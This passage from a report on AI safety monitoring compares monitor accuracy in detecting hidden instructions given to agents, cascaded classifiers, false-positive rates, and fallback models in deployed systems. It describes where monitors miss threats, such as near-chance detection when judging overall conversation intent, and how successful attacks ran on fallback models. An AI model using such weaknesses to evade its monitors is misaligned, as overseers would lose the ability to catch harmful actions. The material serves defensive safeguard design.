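Changing what the monitor judged had a much larger effect. When Gemma judged the intent of the whole conversation, it detected hidden instructions little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.52. When it was given the same text but judged the agent's latest action, the AUC was 0.985. The change lowered the AUC on the split-up tasks by only 0.008.

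Smaller monitors also saved money, but they remained accurate on only some threats. A Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters kept an AUC of at least 0.90 on the split-up tasks. On hidden instructions, even with the better prompt, the AUC fell from 0.98 for the 27-billion-parameter version to 0.81 for the smallest. A developer who chose a monitor by its results on one threat could therefore save money but lose protection against another.

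These results concern agents, but the same trade-off applies to guard models for chat. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard, the strongest single check in Karne's tests, can take a lot of time and computation, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform it. Both points favour using such a model as the second stage of a cascade, where it checks only a small share of the traffic.

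### Current deployments

Cascades differ in what their first stage screens for. Cunningham and colleagues describe systems that OpenAI introduced in 2025, in which a fast classifier flags conversations about high-risk subjects such as biology, and a second check that uses more compute then examines them. Recognising a subject is easier than recognising an attack, so the screening model can be simple, but every harmless question about the subject also goes to the second check. Anthropic's first stage instead screens for attempts to get around the safeguards.

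OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "critical" level for cybersecurity after the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. At that level, the company requires safeguards that robustly prevent malicious use, so it has less room to save money by cutting checks.

False positives can do more than add computation. When the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's current models, wrongly flag a request, a less capable model takes over, originally Claude Opus 4.8. Understanding AI traces the filters to Anthropic's two papers on Constitutional Classifiers. At launch, the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

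That figure is not comparable with the 0.05% of requests in the earlier study, because a session can contain many requests and Fable's safeguards cover more subjects. If every session had 20 requests, each with an independent 0.25% chance of triggering a safeguard, about 4.9% of sessions would trigger one.

Anthropic says it began with a very broad biology filter because the alternative was to delay the model's release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that even the narrower August version blocks dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a cybersecurity classifier added in July blocked one known method of attack in over 99% of cases, though this figure doesn't measure how well it handles new methods.

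Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, because the model was better at cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though the safeguards still trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.2, released in November, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards that make it suitable for general release.

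Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share a model, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of how much the safeguards reduce performance. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Paddo also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model. Handing a request to a weaker model limits what an attacker can gain, but the weaker model still needs adequate checks of its own.

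Some layers need no separate model. Google (2026) lists "conditional system instructions" alongside safety filters as protections outside the model. These are extra directions that the system adds to the prompt in certain situations. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. At Fable 5.2's prices, 200 extra tokens of instructions would add about 7% to the cost of the 2.4-cent answer in the earlier example, far more than the probe and guard cascade would. Caching the instructions, or adding them only to requests that a probe has flagged, would remove most of that cost.
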